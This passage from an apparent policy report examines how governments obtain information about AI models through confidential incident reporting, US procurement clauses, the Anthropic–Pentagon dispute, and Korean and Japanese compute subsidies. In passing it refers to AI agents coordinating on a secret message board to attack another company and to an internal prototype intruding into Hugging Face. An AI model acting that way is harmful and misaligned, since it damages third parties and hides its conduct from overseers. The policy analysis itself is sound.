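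Officials would see this as an advantage, but developers might not after the export order of June 2026. Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court that spring, and under this proposal it might have had to open its models to an assessor sponsored by the Pentagon. The plan answers the objection that companies buy favourable audits well, but because the review is voluntary, developers could decline it and leave the assessors with fewer models.

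The two arrangements could be combined. A research centre could rerun METR's most important tests on the same model and tell the government only whether it got the same results. Officials could then check METR's results without seeing the developer's internal documents, although the developer would still have to consent.

### Aviation's confidential reports

American aviation has long used an intermediary to collect safety information that people might otherwise hide. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Weeks before, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake, but the warning had not reached TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess errors to the agency that could take away their licences.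 In 1976 NASA, which had aviation expertise and no power to punish anyone, took over the scheme.

Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send NASA reports of things that went wrong. Analysts read each report, may call the reporter for details, and warn the FAA and others if they see an urgent hazard. NASA then removes names and other identifying details, returns the identification strip to the reporter as proof of filing, and puts the anonymized report in a public database.

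The protection comes from the FAA, which pays for the scheme:

- Section 91.25 of the federal aviation regulations bars the FAA from using these reports in enforcement action, except for information about accidents or crimes.
- If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it may still record the violation, but it will not fine the person or suspend their licence if they reported to NASA within ten days.
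- This waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent, did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and the person has no other violation in the past five years.

The scheme has received about two million reports since 1976, and roughly 100,000 a year in recent years. That volume shows that people trust it, but it can't be used to estimate how common each kind of error is, because reporters decide what to send and NASA does not investigate each claim. The scheme easily passes the conflict-of-interest test because the airlines neither choose nor pay NASA, and NASA gains nothing from a clean record.

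An AI version could likewise separate the body that collects reports from the body that punishes. CAISI resembles NASA in having technical staff and no power to penalise developers. But NASA's promise works because the FAA agrees to waive a penalty it could otherwise impose. No federal agency licenses AI researchers, so an American scheme would have very little to waive. The European Commission can now fine developers, so it could offer something closer to the FAA's waiver.

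Anonymity would also be much harder to provide. Thousands of crews fly similar aircraft on similar routes, so a report without names could have come from any of them, but only a few companies train the most advanced models. A report that hundreds of agents had used a secret message board to attack another company would identify OpenAI, and perhaps the team. Other developers would learn very little from a version vague enough to hide them. The scheme would work better for small failures that many companies share, such as badly configured tests. Anthropic found its own intrusions only when it searched old test runs, so other companies' records may contain similar failures that nobody has noticed.

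The aviation scheme also excludes accidents and crimes, so it would not have covered the worst events of the summer. Its waiver binds only the FAA, so an airline can still discipline a pilot for the same mistake unless its agreements with staff prevent it. Similarly, a promise of leniency from a government agency would not have helped the researchers whom OpenAI dismissed.

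## Conditions in government purchasing: United States federal contracts

An independent evaluator sees only what a developer agrees to show it, but a government agency can make information a condition of buying the developer's product. A developer that refuses loses the contract. Since 2025 the American government has written such conditions into the rules for most of its civilian purchases of language models. Officials designed the conditions mainly to find out whether a model suits an agency's work and is free of political bias, so agencies learn much less about whether it could help someone attack a power grid.

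### How a purchase produces information

A buyer can get information at four points. The tender can require documents, and the agency can reject any bid without them. The contract can require the seller to disclose more during its term, such as how the seller tests the model. The agency can test the product before accepting it. Finally, the contract can require notice of later changes, which matters because a company that hosts a model on its own servers can replace it overnight without the customer doing anything.

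The seller's promises are legally binding, unlike the memoranda of understanding behind CAISI's testing. An agency can withhold payment, end the contract for default or decline to renew it. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that lies about something important to get paid can owe three times the government's losses, plus a penalty for each false claim. A seller therefore has more reason to be accurate in a contract document than in a confidential briefing.

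### The White House memoranda of 2025

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, tells agencies how to buy technology. In 2025 its director, Russell Vought, issued two memoranda on buying AI. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), the first, came out in April and covers AI systems in general. Its strongest provisions are about testing. Agencies must test bidders' products "to the greatest extent practicable". Contracts must also let agencies keep testing after the purchase, for example every quarter, and vendors must provide the necessary access and time.

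Agencies must use their own data for these tests, and the vendor should not be able to see it. AISI had to bargain with developers in 2023 to stop them logging its tests, whereas a federal buyer can put a similar protection in the contract. An agency may let the vendor run the tests instead, but it must monitor the testing closely and require enough detail for someone else to reproduce the results, if practicable.

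The April memorandum is weaker on later changes. Agencies "should consider" requiring vendors to give notice before adding new features. OMB also encourages but does not require agencies to make vendors meet performance standards before deploying a new version, or return to the old version if the new one falls short.

The second memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), was issued in December to carry out the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order requires the language models that agencies buy to follow two "Unbiased AI Principles": truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The memorandum requires agencies to request some documents, and allows them to request others, to judge whether a model complies.

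| Evidence from the vendor | Must the agency request it? | What the agency can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | Yes | What the developer allows customers to do with the model |
| Model, system or data cards | Yes, though OMB notes that few vendors produce all three | Summaries of training, known risks and safeguards, and benchmark scores |
| User guides and a channel for complaints | Yes | How to use the product and report biased answers |
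| Results and methods of bias tests | Optional | Whether the vendor looked for political bias, and how |
| Benchmark scores for honesty, helpfulness and accuracy | Optional | How the model handles ambiguous questions |
| Training done abroad, and changes made for foreign regulators | Optional | Whether another government's rules shaped the model |
| Model weights | No, and agencies should avoid demanding them where practicable | |

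A vendor can meet the card requirement with the system card that the model's developer has already published. That card may report tests for dangerous abilities, but the agency learns only what is already public. Agencies could get unpublished results through the optional requests, but OMB told them to limit these requests to matters directly relevant to the two principles. An agency would need some other justification to request a developer's unpublished biology tests.

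Writing in Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticised the December memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for applying too little scrutiny to existing contracts. The first criticism is fair, because every evaluation result on OMB's list comes from the vendor. Agencies can partly make up for this by using the testing rights in the April memorandum. On the second point, agencies need to add the new terms to existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", though they should do so before using an option to extend a contract. The December memorandum also expires after two years unless OMB renews it.

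### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies can buy through. On 6 March 2026 it published a draft clause for AI purchases, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Contractors objected strongly, partly because the draft banned foreign AI components, including open-source ones. GSA published a narrower version in June and took comments until 3 August. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that still had serious objections (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the clause.

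GSA issued the final clause at the end of September as a class deviation, a departure from its standing purchasing regulations for a whole category of contracts. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately and had to include it in new contracts from 19 October. They may also add it to existing contracts. The clause stays in force until GSA withdraws it or replaces it with a formal regulation, which would require another round of public comment (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

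| Subject | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases covered | Any contract for AI capabilities | Products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Documents on request | System cards or equivalents, testing methods, known biases and limitations, and other evidence of compliance | Includes documents and testing methods related to the "unbiased AI principles" |
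| Government tests | Automated tests at any time, using the government's own benchmarks | Automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government" |
| Notice of changes for the worse | Within seven days of identifying the change | Within seven days |
| Suspending use of the model | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | At any time |

The March draft also required contractors to make a reasonable effort to give the government access to a replacement model while the old one was still running, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 days for a minor one. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) says the final clause still links notice to access and testing by the buyer, and recommends this link to private companies. The link is good because an agency that learns only the date of a replacement cannot check whether the new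 model still does its job.

Contractors won a limit on disclosure in the June draft of the General Services Administration's AI contract clause. The draft stated that they did not have to reveal source code, model weights or trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). A developer could plausibly call its training methods a trade secret, and perhaps its unpublished safety tests as well. An agency would then have to rely on its own tests to learn about anything the developer withheld on those grounds.

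The final clause dropped most references to the unbiased AI principles, including the list of the principles themselves. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) quotes Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, who thought the earlier requirement unworkable and was relieved by the change. But the government may still test for "unsolicited ideological content", and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worries that officials could use that vague phrase to reject views they dislike. If officials used the testing power mainly this way, vendors would have reason to resist even tests unrelated to politics.

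### Fitness for a purchase and dangerous capabilities

A buyer mostly wants to know whether a product will do the job reliably, protect its data and keep working next year, while a national-security official wants to know what the model could do for an attacker. A model that summarises benefit claims well may also be able to break into a company's network, and testing it on benefit claims won't reveal that.

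Under the final clause, a contractor must report a material change that increases bias, weakens safeguards, or makes the model less accurate or useful. This duty does not cover an update that doubles a model's skill at hacking but leaves its safeguards and ordinary performance unchanged. The June draft also required 30 days' notice before a contractor replaced a model, so the agency would have known that a new model was coming, but not what it could do.

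The government's right to run its own tests is broader. It covers "safety" and "other factors determined by the Government", which could include cyber or biological ability. But the March draft applied this right to the product as set up for government users, normally with safeguards on, so refusals could hide what the model can do. The government also usually tests a product that is already on the market, too late to influence its release.

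OMB deliberately separated the two kinds of testing. Vought's April memorandum does not govern work on general methods for testing AI, such as methods for "red-teaming AI capabilities", when the methods are for the public or the whole government. CAISI does this kind of work, and it makes sense to leave it to specialists, since an office buying a chatbot has neither the staff nor the clearance to test for knowledge of nerve agents. But a purchasing office may see signs of a problem that the specialists would want to know about. The memorandum forbids contracts that stop an agency from "internally disclosing" a vendor's test results, and it's unclear whether that covers telling CAISI.

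The two kinds of information overlap most in cybersecurity. By July 2026, CISA was using Mythos to look for bugs in government software. An agency that tests how well such a tool finds flaws is also measuring an ability that attackers want. But the test measures the model's performance on the agency's own code, and gives little evidence of whether the model could carry out a whole attack by itself.

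### What agencies have received

Neither the published rules nor the reporting on them links any finding about a model's dangerous capabilities to one of these clauses. Agencies may still have received useful information. The GSA clause has been mandatory only since 19 October, and vendors usually give agencies their unpublished documents in confidence. The March draft barred the government from disclosing confidential material unless the law required it.

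Agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year, according to National Law Review, a legal news site. They must also report when they exempt a "high-impact" use, one that seriously affects people's rights or safety, from the government's minimum safeguards, and explain why. Congress can learn from an inventory that a department uses a language model to sort applications, but the inventory need not include the test results the department received from the vendor or show whether anyone checked them.

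An inspector general, the official who audits a department from inside, could find out fairly easily whether agencies are getting new information. For a sample of contracts, the auditor could compare the documents each vendor supplied with its published system card. If the two were usually identical, the requirement would have added almost nothing to what the public knew. The auditor could also count how many agencies had run their own tests, because the right to test produces information only if agencies use it.

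### Companies outside the contract

Purchasing conditions bind only developers that want to sell to the government, and even those developers can keep unreleased models outside the contract. The internal prototype that took part in the attack on Hugging Face was not a product. The final GSA clause gives contractors 72 hours to report a material violation of its terms, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Those terms mainly cover government data, so an intrusion into another company's systems during an internal test probably would not have triggered the reporting duty.

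Agencies also often buy models from companies that didn't develop them. A reseller may hold the contract, a software firm may build the model into a larger product, and a cloud company may run it on its servers. Vought acknowledges in his December memorandum that what the agency can learn then depends on the developer's willingness to work through the middleman. Under the memorandum, companies closer to the developer are expected to provide more information. A reseller, for example, can pass on the system card but can't answer questions about training data it has never seen.

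GSA's solution was the flow-down, a term that the main contractor must put in its contracts with suppliers. The June draft defined four roles, from the developer that trains the model to the company that delivers the finished service, and set separate terms for each. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, pointed out that some AI suppliers have no contract with the government and may not know they are supporting a federal one. PSC (2026), a trade group for government contractors, called the flow-down duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models. These developers may have no dealings with the companies that download their models and sell services based on them.

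The final clause removed the four roles and applies flow-downs only to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia had argued for this approach, writing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The rule is sensible for protecting data, since a company that never receives the data can't leak it, but it works badly for learning about the model. If a cloud company runs the model on its own servers and the developer never sees the government's data, the developer may have no obligations to the agency under the clause, although it knows the model best. The main contractor must still use its "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors, but it can't give the agency information that the developer withholds.

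### When the product costs a dollar

In August 2025 GSA announced that OpenAI would supply ChatGPT Enterprise to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year. Anthropic made a similar offer within a week, and Google then offered Gemini for 47 cents. These deals were part of OneGov, GSA's programme for negotiating discounts for the whole government. OneGov has continued with smaller suppliers, including a Maryland firm whose discounts run until September 2028 (Konkel, 2026, *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*).

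A low price benefits taxpayers, but it deprives the agency of its most direct means of enforcing a vendor's promises, which is withholding payment. Under a $1 contract, the agency can withhold only $1. OMB's December memorandum tells agencies to make disclosure requirements "material to eligibility and payment", but at that price only eligibility matters. If the government ends a contract because of the contractor's failure, GSA's clause also caps the decommissioning costs the contractor owes at 25 percent of the order, or 25 cents on a $1 order.

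A vendor that offers an agency a low price gives up revenue now in the hope of selling at full price later, when thousands of officials have built their work around its product. The agency is in its best position to demand documents and tests before it accepts the offer, because the vendor badly wants the contract and the agency can credibly threaten to choose a competitor. A year later, the vendor knows that switching would mean retraining staff and rebuilding software. The April memorandum requires terms against lock-in, such as rights to move data and models to another supplier. These terms would help an agency keep its bargaining power, but staff may still be unwilling to give up a tool they like.

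Low prices may also make agencies less interested in asking for technical information. Officials who spend millions on a system have to justify the choice to auditors and Congress, and test results help them do so. A product that costs a dollar needs much less justification, even though its failures could be just as serious.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The largest public test of the government's leverage as a buyer was a dispute over how the Pentagon could use Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic had a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, but would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Pentagon gave the company an ultimatum to allow Claude's use for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused, and the government ordered agencies to stop using its products. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause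 Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* calls this a "very public breakup". The Pentagon also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk to keep its products out of military contractors' work, and Anthropic went to court.

The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. Its main argument was that a private supplier should not decide how the armed forces use lawful tools. This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a government but not a software company, and a commander can't plan an operation around each supplier's policies.

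Anthropic argued that today's models are too unreliable to select and attack targets without a human. It also thought the word "lawful" gave too little protection, because agencies can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing, and could use AI to combine them for mass surveillance. The two sides disagreed more about who should set limits where the law is out of date than about what the Pentagon planned to do.

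The Pentagon used its leverage to demand wider use of the model and, in the terms that became public, did not ask for more evidence about it. A buyer could have examined Anthropic's claim about reliability by asking for the company's test results or by testing Claude on realistic military tasks. Such evidence could have shown whether the restriction on weapons was overcautious, but it would not have settled who should decide. OMB's two purchasing memoranda would not have required such evidence for a weapon because they exclude national security systems, though the second encourages agencies to follow it for those systems where practicable.

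GSA's March draft, published about a week after the order to stop using Anthropic, made a similar demand for civilian purchases. It gave the government a licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests because of the supplier's own policies. GSA had dated the clause February, so officials may have started writing it before the dispute escalated. If the rule had survived, civilian officials could have received models that refuse fewer requests, which developers otherwise supply mainly to trusted testers, without any duty to measure what the models would then do. GSA dropped both terms from the June draft after contractors objected. Pullin and colleagues had considered the two terms among the biggest practical problems for companies that sell products with built-in safeguards.

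The government's threat to stop buying hurt Anthropic but did not change its terms. By April, officials who were supposed to be giving up Anthropic's products were negotiating for access to Mythos. A buyer that ends a contract also loses its rights under it to documents, tests and notice. CAISI, whose agreement with Anthropic did not depend on a purchase, was reportedly testing Mythos that month.

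## Computing power in exchange for evaluation: South Korea and Japan

Anthropic could afford to lose its federal contracts, but a start-up that needs a government's help to train its model is in a weaker position. Training a large model can take hundreds or thousands of specialised chips (GPUs) for months. South Korea and Japan help their own companies pay for this computing power, with conditions attached. A government that pays in stages can inspect what a company has built before deciding whether to pay for more.

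### South Korea's contest

In June 2025 South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT opened the Independent AI Foundation Model project, a contest to build general-purpose Korean models. The models were meant to reach at least 95 percent of the performance of leading models released in the previous six months. The ministry planned to support up to five teams, test them every six months, and reduce their number after each round. The tests were to cover safety as well as performance, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korean-Style ChatGPT in the Works*. The government's share of the costs depended partly on how openly a team would release its model, which presumably gave teams a financial reason to disclose more.

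In August the ministry chose teams led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. They were to share 200 billion won (about $150 million) in support, according to The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025). Much of the public money went toward chips. The South Korean government's April spending plan, *'국가 AI역량 강화방안' 후속조치* (2025), had set aside 157.6 billion won to lease about 2,000 GPUs.

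The Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies* reports that Upstage, NC AI and LG could each use 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips or 1,024 of its older H100s. The ministry also planned to spend 10 billion won on shared training data and 20 billion won on broadcast video, and to give each team 2.8 billion won for its own datasets. SK Telecom and Naver Cloud received no chips at first because they were leasing theirs to the project for rival teams to use. Some teams then reportedly struggled to get the leased chips to run at full performance, and the ministry postponed the first evaluation from December to January (The Korea Times (2025)).

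### Training from scratch

The first evaluation gave 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for the judgement of ten outside experts, and 25 for the opinions of 49 expert users. The experts studied each team's technical report and training logs, according to DigitalToday. AISI doesn't get this kind of information about how the leading developers train their top models.

The experts needed these records because the ministry required each team to train its own model and not adapt a foreign one. A team could use open-source designs, but it had to start with fresh weights. A training log can help show whether it did. At each step the log records the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. A model with random weights gives every token in its vocabulary roughly the same probability, so its loss starts near

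ln *V*,

where *V* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that is about 11.5. A model that starts from somebody else's trained weights usually begins much lower. A dishonest team could fake a log, so an assessor who wanted to be sure would have to rerun part of the training from a saved checkpoint.

Naver Cloud passed the benchmarks but failed the independence test. Naver said in its technical report that it had used an existing open model's weights for its video and audio encoders, the parts that turn images and sound into a form the model can use. In a briefing transcribed in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project as Naver Cloud Fails* (2026), the vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, said that using outside encoders was common. He objected that Naver had left the weights frozen and so had not done its own training on that part of the model.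 Naver answered that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed part was small, but the evaluation had already closed.

Critics had also complained about how Upstage and SK Telecom credited other people's work. The ministry checked both teams' technical reports and concluded that they had designed and trained their own models. It treated the complaints as an ethical matter that did not affect whether the teams passed.

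The ministry's decision on Naver was defensible under its own definition, but Ryu's promise to make the definition more specific suggests that the standard had been unclear. Naver also lost its place because of something it had disclosed, which could lead other teams to write vaguer reports. But hiding the borrowing would have been risky, because anyone with both sets of weights can compare them, and the project encouraged teams to release their models openly.

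NC AI was also eliminated because of its low score. The ministry opened a new call for applications to fill the vacancy, offering the new team 768 B200 chips. In February 2026 it added Motif Technologies, a start-up it had turned down the year before.

### The second evaluation

In August 2026 the ministry tested the four remaining teams. A quarter of the points came from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of skills such as coding, scientific reasoning and factual accuracy. Another 15 points came from a benchmark run by Korea's National Information Society Agency (NIA). The scores are from 서 (2026), *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개*.

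| Part of the evaluation | Maximum | Average of four teams | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 25 | 9.48 | 11.9 (Motif) |
| NIA benchmark | 15 | 13.05 | 13.4 (SK Telecom) |
| Outside experts | 35 | 28.75 | 29.5 (LG) |
| Expert users | 15 | 10.53 | 11.6 (SK Telecom) |
| Members of the public | 10 | 7.03 | 7.6 (LG) |

Motif scored 47 on the index, ahead of Upstage on 37, SK Telecom on 35 and LG on 31. The ministry said this was the best result for any model from outside the United States and China, but it still eliminated Motif. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, quotes Ryu as saying that Motif had done somewhat worse on "usability and applicability". Motif could be eliminated despite leading on the index because its ten-point lead over Upstage was worth only about 2.5 points out of 100 under the weighting.

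At first the ministry did not reveal which team had led in each category. It released the figures two days later, after complaints about a "blind evaluation" (Money Today, *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models*, 2026). Motif filed an objection and asked for detailed scores and criteria (Lee, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, 2026). At the end of September, the other three teams were still the only ones in the project. The figures released in August name only the best team in each category, so outsiders cannot use them to check Motif's total.

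Officials learned how the four models compared on a common set of tests, one of which an outside organisation ran. They learned much less from the NIA benchmark about which team was ahead, because the best score was only 0.35 points above the average.

### Tuning models to the tests

A developer that knows how officials will score its model can train it for those tests without making it much better at anything else. Korean critics call this "benchmaxing". The first evaluation had a related weakness, because ten of its points came from comparing each model with a foreign model that the team had chosen as its target. Upstage and LG both got all ten, but a team could have made those points easier to get by choosing a weaker target.

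The ministry used the Artificial Analysis index for the second evaluation, and the ranking changed sharply. LG had led the benchmarks in January with 33.6 points out of 40, but came last of the four on the index in August (서 (2026), in *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'*). The change shows how much the result depended on the choice of test, but it doesn't prove that LG had tuned its model to the earlier tests, because both the models and the tests had changed.

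Someone then raised the same complaint about the second evaluation. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to investigate, and the company found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*. The ministry accepted this and did not change the scores. Artificial Analysis was well placed to investigate, but it was also judging its own product. A stronger check would be to give the models new questions of the same kind and see whether their scores fell. As the funder, the ministry could also have asked to search the teams' training data for the test questions.

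*독파모 3차 평가 어떻게* (서, 2026) collected further suggestions from outside experts for the third evaluation. Ahn Kwang-seop of Sejong University wanted a wider range of benchmarks, because reusing old ones encourages developers to tune their models to them. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University would use foreign indexes only as a pass mark or for 20 to 30 percent of the score, so that public money isn't spent on climbing a foreign leaderboard. The index's weight was already within that range in August. Park Seung-hee, an executive at a Korean data company, proposed recording exactly which version of a model the evaluators used, so that others could repeat the test.

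Kim Jang-hyun of Sungkyunkwan University asked for concrete targets in advance so that companies could prepare and would accept the result. Advance targets are fair to the companies but make it easier to tune models to the test unless the questions stay secret. The ministry planned to settle the criteria in consultation with the three remaining teams, which carries the same risk.

### Japan's GENIAC programme

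Japan supports many more companies than South Korea does, without a knockout contest. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) and NEDO, a state agency that funds research, started the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge (GENIAC) in February 2024. A METI presentation by 杉之尾 lists 29 billion yen, roughly $200 million at the time, for speeding up AI development. GENIAC was in its fourth cycle in 2026, with 16 projects (METI).

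The programme pays part of the companies' bill for computing power. Under the 2026 call, NEDO covers half the costs of a large company and two-thirds of those of a smaller one. The support normally lasts six months, except for models that a company builds from scratch and tries out with users.

As part of GENIAC, METI and NEDO also run a community where companies are meant to share what they learn while developing their models, but their summaries of the programme don't specify what a company must reveal there. A company has reason to share solutions to common engineering problems but withhold methods that give it an advantage. At an event in May 2025, 18 supported companies presented their work to about 120 people (METI (2026)). The audience included potential customers and investors, so the companies had little reason to dwell on their models' failures.

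The performance results are more useful to officials. According to NEDO, METI published detailed results for each company it had supported, and some of the models performed comparably to the best in the world. NEDO helps to run the programme, so it had an interest in a favourable verdict. The South Korean ministry has the same conflict of interest, and Ryu announced the August results as proof that the country was strengthening its place among the top three AI powers. Publication at least lets others examine the scores.

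Japan has since begun to concentrate more of its support on one developer. Noetra, a company founded by SoftBank and other firms, leads a five-year project to build Japanese models with government aid. The company plans to release an improved model every year, and METI plans further aid after the first year, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project* (2026). METI could test each new model before paying more.

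### Whether anyone tested for dangerous capabilities

South Korea's AI Safety Institute helped assess safety and reliability in the first evaluation. In the second, safety was one of seven subjects in the NIA benchmark. If the subjects counted equally, safety was worth about two points out of 100, so a team could do badly on it and still win. The ministry has not published the safety scores separately.

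The institute's remit includes more serious dangers. Its page *AI Safety Assessment* gives two examples of risks that need national attention: models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could get around human oversight. The published scoring mentions neither, and none of the nine tests in the Artificial Analysis index is designed to measure them. The institute may have tested for these abilities privately, but there is no public evidence that it did.

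The government's first official safety evaluation of a model took place outside the project. In December 2025 the government reported that a model from Kakao had scored higher on several safety benchmarks than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3 (MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025)). Kakao had applied to the project that summer and been rejected, so the evaluation was not a condition of the project's support. Both comparison models dated from 2024, so they were fairly easy to beat.

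In Japan, NEDO's summaries of the computing support mention performance but not tests for dangerous abilities. NEDO deals with safety in a separate prize contest for technology that finds and reduces the risks of generative AI (NEDO). The contest may produce better tests, but it doesn't require companies that get subsidised chips to take them.

This gap may have mattered little so far, because models well behind the best American ones are less likely to have new dangerous abilities. But several of the Korean models are meant for open release, so the best time to test them is beforehand, while the government still controls the next allocation of chips.

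### Small grants and large developers

The ministry valued the chips for South Korea's third stage at about 120 billion won (about $90 million), or 40 billion won for each of the three teams over six months. Microsoft said in January 2025 that it would spend around $80 billion on AI data centres in a single financial year, which is about $90 million every ten hours.

A grant of this size gives a developer like Microsoft or Anthropic no reason to share its training logs. A leading model's logs are also more valuable to competitors, so its developer would give up more by sharing them for the same grant. Anthropic had already refused to change its terms for a Pentagon agreement potentially worth more than twice the Korean allocation.

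Naver's case suggests that offering computing power in exchange for evaluation can give a government little leverage, even inside South Korea. The company owned enough chips to lease some to its rivals, and it chose not to reapply after the ministry eliminated it from the contest (Bizhankook). Motif, which had a small research staff, joined the contest and took the tests. A government is therefore likely to learn most from the developers with the fewest resources, whose models are usually not the ones that worry national-security officials.

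By September the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, had described the project's evaluation system as "lagging behind global standards", and the ministry was reviewing its plans (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). In October the ministry confirmed that the contest would continue, with two finalists due in February 2027. South Korea now plans to spend much more through a separate programme for frontier models, which is to start in March with 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion), according to Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*.

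The new programme's budget is about 40 times that for chips in the contest's third stage, so its conditions should matter even to South Korea's largest companies. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the government to define its goals first, because the most advanced models keep improving. Bae has said that the country needs such a model partly to respond to cyber threats. A model capable of that could also help an attacker, so the ministry has a strong reason to make cyber testing a condition of the funding from the start.

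## Voluntary public reporting: the White House commitments and the OECD framework

A government that offers chips or contracts can set conditions only for developers that want what it offers. It can also ask every developer to make the same public promises or answer the same questions, which costs very little and needs no testing staff. The White House tried this in 2023, the G7 countries in 2025 and France in 2026. In each case the companies decided what to publish, so officials and the public had to work out how much they could learn from the published information.

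### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to attack their own models in tests, protect the models' weights and report publicly on what the models could do. They also promised to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. The administration created no system for checking whether the companies kept these promises.

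In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked each against what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. A company earned a point only if its public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

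OpenAI came first with 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 percent and Google with 76.7 percent. Apple came last with 13.3 percent, and the average was 53.3 percent. The order at the top means little, because OpenAI and Anthropic were one indicator apart and the two scorers initially agreed on only 76 percent of the scores. Two people awarding points at random, at about the study's average rate, would agree roughly half the time. The scorers often disagreed because the commitments were vague. For example, it is hard to decide what counts as "advancing privacy".

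The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Their average on that commitment is 17 percent if Palantir scored zero and 23 percent if it got full marks, and the study reports both scores for Palantir. Some companies may have scored low because they sensibly keep security details secret.

Four indicators covered the sharing of information:

| Indicator | Companies with a point, out of 16 | Evidence that earned it |
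|---|---|---|
| Belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 | Membership of a consortium run by CAISI |
| Shares non-public information with other companies | 9 | For Amazon and Anthropic, membership of the Frontier Model Forum |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 | Mostly membership of the Frontier Model Forum |
| Shares non-public information with governments | 2 | Agreements that let CAISI test models |

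Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing with governments. Every company could meet the easiest indicator by joining the consortium. However, Wang and colleagues found no evidence that members gave the government non-public information through it, and they also did not count selling AI to the government or testifying to Congress.

### What public evidence can show about private sharing

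A company could share information and still get a zero in this study if the researchers found no published evidence of it. Google got a zero for sharing with governments, although AISI had reportedly tested Gemini Ultra before its launch. Wang and colleagues excluded press reports and relied on what companies disclosed about themselves. This was fair to the companies, which could all raise their scores by publishing more, but the study therefore missed one of the earliest known cases of a government testing an unreleased model.

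Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a developer could have privately kept its promise to share information with governments. It may also not have been allowed to reveal what it told an intelligence agency. A lack of public evidence therefore doesn't show that a developer broke its promise. A testing agreement allows officials to receive a model, but it doesn't show that they received one or learned anything from it. The reports that CAISI and AISI published on OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet are stronger evidence than the agreements.

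Companies' own claims to have kept a promise are not much help either. Meta said that publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations met the commitment to share information. Wang and colleagues gave it credit for public reporting, but not for giving governments information that wasn't already public. They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count, and that companies report on their progress after a set period, such as six months. The agency receiving the information could also publish the names of the companies that supplied any.

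The companies' safety frameworks have a similar problem. A safety framework is a developer's policy for identifying and controlling catastrophic risks, and twelve companies published one after an international summit in Seoul in 2024. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored them in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic did best with 34 percent, Cohere did worst with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

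These scores measure what the companies promised in writing, so a low score doesn't prove that a company is careless or withholds information from officials. Stelling and colleagues also concede that the standard is demanding for such a young industry. But a company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on each criterion would score 54 percent, so most could promise much more than they do.

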